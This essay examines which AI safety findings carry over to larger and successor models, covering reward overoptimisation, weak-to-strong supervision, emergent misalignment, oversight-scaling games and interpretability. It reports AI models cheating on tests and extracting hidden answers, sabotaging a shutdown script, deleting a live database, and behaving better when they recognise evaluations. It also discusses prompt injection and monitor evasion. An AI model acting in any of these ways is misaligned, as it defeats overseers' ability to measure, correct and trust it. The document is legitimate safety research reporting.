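| Module, as in V-JEPA 2 | Applies only if the module keeps its objective. JEPA replaces next-token prediction. | General findings about transformers probably apply. Findings about particular LLM features do not. | Mostly does not apply, because the planner chooses the actions. |
| Partner, as in AlphaProof | Applies, since next-token prediction and RL both remain. | Applies to the network until further training changes it. | Applies to what the network proposes, but not to what the whole system accepts. |
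| Teacher, as in subliminal learning | Findings about imitation apply. Others depend on how developers train the student. | Does not apply to a student with a new architecture. | Visible habits often apply. Hidden traits may, but usually more weakly without a shared starting point. |
| Designer, as in AI-led research | Applies to the successor only if it has the same objective. | Applies to the successor only if it has a similar structure. | Applies to the designer while it works, but not directly to the successor. |

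## Which findings about present models hold for larger ones

Findings about a model should be most likely to hold for a successor that has the same design and is only larger or trained for longer. Even then, some kinds of findings carry over better than others.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters flatters its users in 30% of conversations. That result alone gives little reason to expect a rate of 30% rather than 5% or 80% in a model ten times as large. If the rate rises steadily across five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, researchers can extrapolate the trend to larger models. But they can't tell from the trend alone at what size it will change.

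Researchers can best extrapolate a finding to larger models when they know the mechanism behind it, because they can then check whether the conditions it depends on hold in the new model. For example, models may flatter users because human raters reward agreement and larger models are better at guessing what a rater believes. If so, flattery should become more common as models grow, as long as both conditions hold, and less common if developers change what the raters reward.

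### Optimising a learned reward

To train a model on human preferences, developers usually start by training a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the main model to score well on it. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, so beyond some point, training for higher scores makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

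They needed a measure of how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the probabilities haven't changed, KL is 0. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the original model gave once in a thousand attempts, KL is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

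Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its "gold" score counted as the truth. The researchers used its preferences to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was RL. With d = √KL, the gold score followed these formulas:

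- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up later. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per question. At d = 5 the gold score would be back where it started, even though the proxy score might still be rising.

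Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (KL of about 6) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (KL of about 10), where the formula predicted the result well. α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak score for proxies of other sizes. The size of the model they were optimising mattered less, though they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

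They also suggest why the curve has this shape. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the score would be noise, but true quality would still rise. The decline therefore needs another cause, most likely that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get very long.

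Later work supports parts of this for other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, M, and derived this rule:

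gain ∝ √min(log M, KL)

The idea behind the rule is simple. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1, so for large n the gain grows as √KL. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log 2M), however hard developers optimise.

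In the experiments, the amount of preference data, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the preference labels had no noise). A plain logarithm fit almost as well in several settings. √(log M) rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in data, so adding preference data makes optimisation safer only slowly.

This is the most convincing case of transfer in this area, since it has a trend, a successful advance prediction and a partial explanation. But neither gold-model study used real human preferences, and Aouad and colleagues did not train the main model. Gao and colleagues also warn that their law may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

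### Weak models supervising stronger ones

Preference training relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what might happen when models outgrow their supervisors, using a small model in place of the human:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, and it then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
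2. They fine-tuned a much stronger model on these labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that only copied the weak model would have a PGR of 0.

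The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Plain fine-tuning gave these results:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the strong model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even across wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest models | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | From almost nothing to over 40% | Falls |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little or no improvement |

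The trend goes in different directions on different tasks, so no single trend can be extrapolated to superhuman models. The results are also worst on preference prediction, the task closest to what developers would need.

Better methods helped on some tasks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the strong model's own confident predictions. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using a series of intermediate-sized models, each supervising the next, improved results in chess but did not help with preference prediction.

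Burns and colleagues list two main ways their setup differs from the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so copying human mistakes may be easy for them, whereas the strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models. Second, the pretraining data contained human-level performance on many of the tasks, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman performance. Both differences could make the published results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues add that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, and that these models might generalise differently.

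The point about imitation undermines one of the paper's most encouraging trends, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes even though the training rewarded copying. If this happened because small models' errors are hard for large models to imitate, there is no reason to expect the same trend with human errors. A small experiment with image models partly addresses the other difference. A strong model that had never seen any labels in pretraining still clearly outperformed the old network that supervised it.

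### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should rule over humans. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code requested for educational purposes. It therefore seems to depend more on the model's apparent reason for writing the code than on the code itself.

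Turner and colleagues soon reproduced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the smallest with only half a billion parameters. This suggested that the effect hardly depended on scale.

The largest replication so far found different results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. For each open model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, and they ran everything twice with different random seeds. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings.

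GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, and it was 0.90 when the training data was medical.

A developer who had tested only models below 100 billion parameters with insecure code might have concluded that the problem was rare. But the correlation is weak support for a forecast, because it comes from 13 models and the few very large ones differ from the rest in other ways besides size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier study by Dickson of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones seemed, if anything, less affected.

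Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They tracked eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice, and subtracted each model's pre-fine-tuning baseline. Models with almost the same overall rate behaved badly in quite different ways, although the researchers trained each combination only once. A trend in the overall rate could therefore hide opposite trends in individual behaviours.

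*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes evidence for a proposed mechanism, in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. Learning to be misaligned in general apparently fits the training data better and more stably than learning only a narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. If so, the outcome depends on whether a model has learned this general concept and how strongly fine-tuning reinforces it, and size matters only by affecting these two factors.

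Schreiber and Goldstein's results over the course of training are consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, while its answers elsewhere were still normal, and it became misaligned only later. Across all the affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. The length of training can therefore matter as much as the size of the model, and a comparison across sizes that ignores training length may confuse their effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a further objection by Minder and colleagues, who consider training on narrow data alone an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in ordinary data.

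A related effect has a much more consistent trend. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs. In six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment on harmful requests increased more with each step up in size. The suggested reason is that this kind of training relies on a model's ability to use information in its context, and larger models are better at that. Because that ability has grown with scale for years, this trend seems more likely to continue than the one for insecure code, though it comes from a single model family.

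### How oversight scales

Developers hope to use trusted AI models to supervise more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well this works as the gap between the two widens. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

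p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. They expected a line with a plateau at each end, because below some level of ability a model can't play the game at all, and above another level extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses.

The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher:

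| Game | What more general ability does | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia (villagers look for a hidden killer) | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate (a judge decides between two debaters) | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code (a reviewer looks for hidden flaws in a program) | Helps both sides, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames (a monitor tries to contain an AI in a story) | Helps the monitor, hardly affects the AI | 9.4% |

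Debate looks best, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no better than chance.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If both sides improve equally with general ability, and overseers have a 600-point advantage over opponents of the same ability, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 76% of the time in one step, 83% in two and 80% in four. Without that advantage, it succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Dividing the gap into steps therefore helps when the game already favours the overseer, but can lower the chance of success when it doesn't.

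The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the percentages. Engels and colleagues calculated the percentages by assuming that the fitted lines continue without a plateau, although their own theory predicts plateaus. The opponents were also following instructions to play a role, and the general ratings reflect what voters like as well as what models can do. A trend can also be misleading when its cause isn't known. In the code game, stronger models won more often as attackers, but only because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder for reviewers to catch than those of weaker models.

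### Findings that changed direction

In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then tested still larger models and found that on six of the eleven, performance fell and then rose as models grew. One worked example in the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all of them.

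*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which describes the contest, discusses an explanation for some of these curves, namely that a task can contain an easier one that distracts the model. Take a two-choice question with a "not" in it. Let k be the chance that a model knows the relevant fact and v the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the fact, its accuracy is

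(1 − k)/2 + kv

A small model with k = 0 gets 50%. A medium-sized one with k = 0.8 and v = 0.1 gets 18%, because it usually answers the question as if the "not" weren't there. A large one with k = v = 0.95 gets 93%. Both abilities improve throughout, yet the score falls before it rises. Someone who understood this in 2022 could have predicted the recovery, rather than extrapolating further decline from the curve.

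On a prompt injection task, by contrast, performance first improved with model size and then got worse. In prompt injection, text that a model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. *Inverse Scaling* describes prompt injection as one of the problems most likely to keep getting worse as models grow, because larger models are better at following instructions wherever they appear.

Bad behaviour can also appear abruptly as models grow. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a simulated self-driving car trained to keep traffic moving, with the average speed of all cars as its reward. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, and somewhat larger ones merged better, but still larger ones parked the car across the on-ramp. For example, ten cars at 50 km/h average 50, but nine at 60 and one at a standstill average 54. The reward favoured blocking the ramp at every network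 size, so studying the reward would have revealed more than extrapolating from the smaller networks. Steinhardt also reports that language models began adapting their opinions to the user's only above roughly 10 billion parameters.

The readability of models' written reasoning is a more recent example. Many safety plans rely on it, because a monitor can look for signs of bad intentions before a model acts. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic raised early doubts about whether it would last, finding that on most of the tasks they studied, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning they wrote down. But in December 2025 OpenAI reported that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that RL at the scale of the time had not made monitoring materially harder. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less readable than that of earlier models.

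One likely reason is that developers usually score only the final result in RL. Reasoning starts out as ordinary English because pretraining was on human text, but rewarding only the result does not keep it that way as RL changes the model. If this is right, readability depends more on the amount and type of RL than on size, and the 2025 result was true only for the amount of RL used at the time. But one model does not establish a trend, and developers could respond by training in ways that keep the reasoning readable.

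### When a model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same thing in a small model as in a large one. This fails if capable models notice that they are in a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b when it takes a situation for real and at rate c when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, researchers measure

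(1 − a)b + ac

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, but only 1% if it recognises 90%. If successive models improved from 2% to 90%, a chart of their measured rates would show misbehaviour almost disappearing, even though their behaviour in real use had not changed.

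OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this in September 2025. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the same project, training against deception cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The researchers cautioned that part of this improvement might come from the model recognising the tests more often, because it misbehaved less when it recognised them.

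Reports on newer models are consistent with this. Anthropic found in late 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases. In February 2026 Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found so much awareness of being tested that it didn't think its usual tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further work. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

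In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues examined 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters for internal signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and found that these signs grew roughly as a power of model size. An obvious mechanism is that telling an artificial situation from a real one depends on noticing details, which models get better at with scale. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use, but they would have to keep improving the tests as models improve.

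The published rates are also probably too low, because most count only cases where a model writes that it suspects a test. A model whose reasoning is harder to read could therefore seem less aware of tests than its predecessor even if it recognises more of them.

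## What became of safety research on earlier systems

Safety researchers in 2016 made much the same bet as those today, that the methods they studied would be part of advanced AI systems, and we can now see how it turned out. Most of their experiments used agents that learned video games or simulated movements through reinforcement learning, or networks that classified images. None of these systems could write a paragraph, so any finding that also applies to the language models of 2026 has held up across a much bigger change than a tenfold increase in size.

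### Learning from human preferences

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems as ready for experiments. One was scalable oversight. People can't carefully check everything an agent does in training, so the agent has to learn from a small number of careful judgements. The paper suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions when no human judgement is available, with Atari games as a toy example.

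A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did something very similar. Three processes ran side by side:

1. An agent acted, and an RL algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
3. Gradient descent adjusted a reward model to predict these choices.

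If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted chance that a person prefers the clip with the higher reward depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

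With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but it beat the RL baseline in the racing game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. Labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. In less than an hour, the researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

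Two papers from 2018 extended the idea. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the agent also learned from recordings of people playing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed a research direction that assumes models can learn users' intentions accurately enough. It argued that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples.

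Then came language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace their method back to the work on simulated robots and Atari. They hired about 40 contractors and used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the pairs with the same formula as in 2017.
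3. PPO trained the language model to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts. Each prompt was a one-step task, with one complete answer and one reward.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time.

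One finding from 2017 carried over less directly. Christiano and colleagues had found that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, agents exploited what it had missed. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through RL. They relied partly on a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from the examples:

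r − β log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities after and before RL. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes sense only if the starting model is already fairly good, unlike an Atari agent that starts with random moves.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, used nearly the same method. Developers have since begun using language models to make many of the comparisons. To train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, developers scored mathematics and code automatically, but for general requests they still used reward models trained on preferences. Preference learning is now one of several parts of post-training, and it is most useful where no program can check the answer.

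Preference learning is the clearest case of safety research on old systems that mattered for new ones, but it wasn't a complete success for safety. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Preference learning also made language models much easier to sell, so developers had reasons besides safety to adopt it.

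### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues also illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. They expected such behaviour to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

A real example followed within months, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

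DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward along the way to its goal. One safe form of shaping pays for changes in progress. If Φ(s) measures how far along the course a boat is, then a move from s to s′ earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If later rewards aren't discounted, rewards for progress add up to zero around any closed loop, because the boat loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners gave the full reward every time, so circling increased the score. But rewarding progress requires a formula for measuring it, and nobody has one for "write a useful program".

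Ten years later, the problem is interfering with the measurement of AI progress. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

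METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate depends on how one counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may not come entirely from the model. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

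Reward hacking can also have consequences outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The prediction from 2016 has therefore held up well, even though the boat and GPT-5.6 Sol have little in common beyond training by RL. The early work was less successful at finding solutions. Amodei and colleagues suggested ten approaches, from capping the reward to combining several rewards, and Christiano and colleagues soon found problems with one of them, a reward model that stops learning before RL begins. Amodei and colleagues also suggested the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that an honest agent would not exploit, but warned that a capable agent might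 recognize it and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

Evaluators now have a similar worry. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models cheated much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

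### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. In 2020 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 problem list, and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and they could read from the parameters how later layers combine simple features into complex ones. One neuron, for example, detects cars by combining features for windows above and wheels below. They called such connected groups of features circuits.

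They also found neurons with several unrelated meanings, including one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. This turned out to be a serious obstacle in language models too. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, where Olah then worked, tackled it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes the activity x inside a model as a sum of many possible features:

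x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the model's activity, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum match x while pushing most f values to zero, so only a few features are active for any piece of text. In 2024 the group extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

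Researchers needed new concepts to understand attention, because InceptionV1 has nothing like it. In 2021 the Anthropic group found that small transformers contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

By 2025 researchers could trace some chains of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before those for Austin. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That year, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how the model counts the characters in a line to predict when to start a new one.

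Developers have begun to use such methods in safety tests. Anthropic researchers used them to find and then suppress the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test. But simpler tools sometimes work better. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than basic classifiers at detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

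The general ideas from research on image networks carried over to language models better than the specific results did. Knowing how the image network InceptionV1 detects cars does not help anyone understand Claude, but the idea that features combine into circuits applies to language models too, as does the problem of neurons with several meanings. Researchers might have discovered both just as quickly if they had started with language models.

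### Gridworlds, interruptions and side effects

Other research from the same years seems to have had much less direct use. In 2017 Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published eight gridworlds, tiny grids of coloured squares that each test for one safety problem. The agent sees a reward, but not the score that measures whether it behaved as its designers wanted. Neither of the two RL algorithms they tried did well.

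Researchers built on this work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), Kenton and colleagues used new gridworlds to test whether agents avoid catastrophes in places they haven't seen. Combining several models helped, as did a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. As late as 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds to test a proposal for making them accept shutdown. But developers and outside evaluators now mostly test language models with conversations, software tasks and simulated workplaces.

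Researchers probably moved away from gridworlds mainly because methods changed. A gridworld agent's training doesn't include what a vase is, or that people dislike having theirs broken. A language model's training text covers both, so researchers learn more from testing how the model uses that information. The gridworlds' distinction between a visible reward and a hidden score is still in use. METR makes a similar comparison when it checks whether a model cheated to get a passing score.

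Safely interruptible agents are a different case. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how to stop an RL agent from learning to avoid human interruptions. They showed that the answer depends on the learning rule. Two common rules update the value of an action towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

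Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, Q is the estimated value of an action and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but an operator stops the robot there half the time, which leaves it with nothing. A detour is worth 7. If we ignore the discount, Sarsa learns that the corridor is worth 5 on average, so it takes the detour, which avoids the operator. Q-learning assumes the best next action, so it still values the corridor at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has the property they wanted and that a small change gives it to Sarsa.

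Developers normally train language models with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, not Q-learning. Like Sarsa, these methods learn from what actually happened. If an interrupted attempt counted as a failure, training would discourage whatever led to the interruption. Developers could avoid this by leaving interrupted attempts out of training, so the earlier result on interruption is still a useful warning.

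The theorem also covers only one reason to resist interruption. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. There is no sign that o3 had learned this from earlier interruptions. A more likely cause is that training rewarded it for finishing tasks. Jessica Taylor had described this possibility in the talk that MIRI published in 2017. If a robot has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich, and the remaining risk is that someone switches it off, it can raise its chances by preventing the shutdown. Her informal argument applies to o3 more directly than the theorem does.

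Penalties for side effects attracted more attention. In 2019 the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, still listed side effects and reward hacking as research areas. Amodei and colleagues had first considered the simplest penalty, which measures how much the world differs from its initial state. They rejected it immediately because the agent would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example while carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or no change.

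Turner and colleagues later proposed a penalty that avoids measuring the world directly:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal, i, after taking action a or after doing nothing (∅). The method penalizes the agent for breaking a vase, because that changes what the agent can still achieve, and for gaining a lot of power, for the same reason. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (2020) made the method work in SafeLife, a game with far more complicated surroundings than a simple gridworld.

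No published training method for a leading language model seems to include such a penalty, although laboratories that keep their methods private could be using one. The problem still occurs. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes.

The penalties probably lost out partly because they were hard to define, even for a cleaning robot. For a coding agent, it is harder still to say what doing nothing would mean. The other likely reason is that learning from people was a strong alternative. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on side effects at DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who worked on reward modelling there, compared the two approaches in 2018. They agreed that a strong reason to rely on human feedback alone was that a system might learn some safety-relevant concepts without extra work. Pretraining on human text has since made this argument much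 stronger.

A fourth idea, a classifier that must either answer accurately or report that it is uncertain and ask a person, had a limitation that its supporters recognised from the start. Taylor presented the classifier in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published the following year. If the right rule is on a finite list of candidates that each give a definite answer, the classifier asks only when the remaining candidates disagree. Each question then eliminates at least one candidate, so a list of 100 needs at most 99 questions. But a network with just 1,000 parameters that can each take two values gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which makes the guarantee useless. Taylor said that the method worked only for very simple classes of model. It didn't scale even within the methods of its time, so its failure didn't depend on a change of paradigm.

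### The technical assumptions of 2018

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that a change of technology could make existing safety work irrelevant, and published a list of technical assumptions behind machine learning that might not last. Krakovna and Leike then rated how much safety research relied on each assumption and how likely the assumption was to hold for general AI. They described the ratings as quick, intuitive judgements. Their audience added the assumption in the last row of the table.

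| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike's view in 2018 | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends before use begins | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to go beyond | Mostly holds. AlphaProof's training on variants of a problem is an exception. |
| Reinforcement learning | Safety work relies on it strongly, and its absence from general AI would be very surprising | Holds, usually after pretraining |
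| Markov decision processes, where an agent acts in separate steps and the present state contains all it needs | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to go beyond | Partly holds. Models act in steps, but their context shows only part of the situation. |
| Stable data with independent examples | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to go beyond | Roughly holds in pretraining. In RL, the data changes as the model does. |
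| A finite set of possible actions | Safety work relies on it strongly, but they did not strongly expect it to last | Holds for language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens. Robots often need continuous movements. |
| Actions whose effects the designer specifies | Unsure of the meaning. They took it to mean that an agent can't invent new actions. | Mostly fails. A model that writes and runs code can do things that nobody listed. |
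| Gradient-based learning | Much work on objectives does not depend on it | Holds |
| Models with a fixed set of parameters | Much work on objectives does not depend on it | Holds, although many systems also look things up in documents |
| Separate tasks or objectives | Disagreed about how much safety work relies on it | Partly holds. RL uses separate tasks, but one model serves for all of them. |
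| Probabilistic inference | Unsure what the alternative would be | Partly holds. Models predict probabilities, but developers fit one set of parameters instead of weighing many. |
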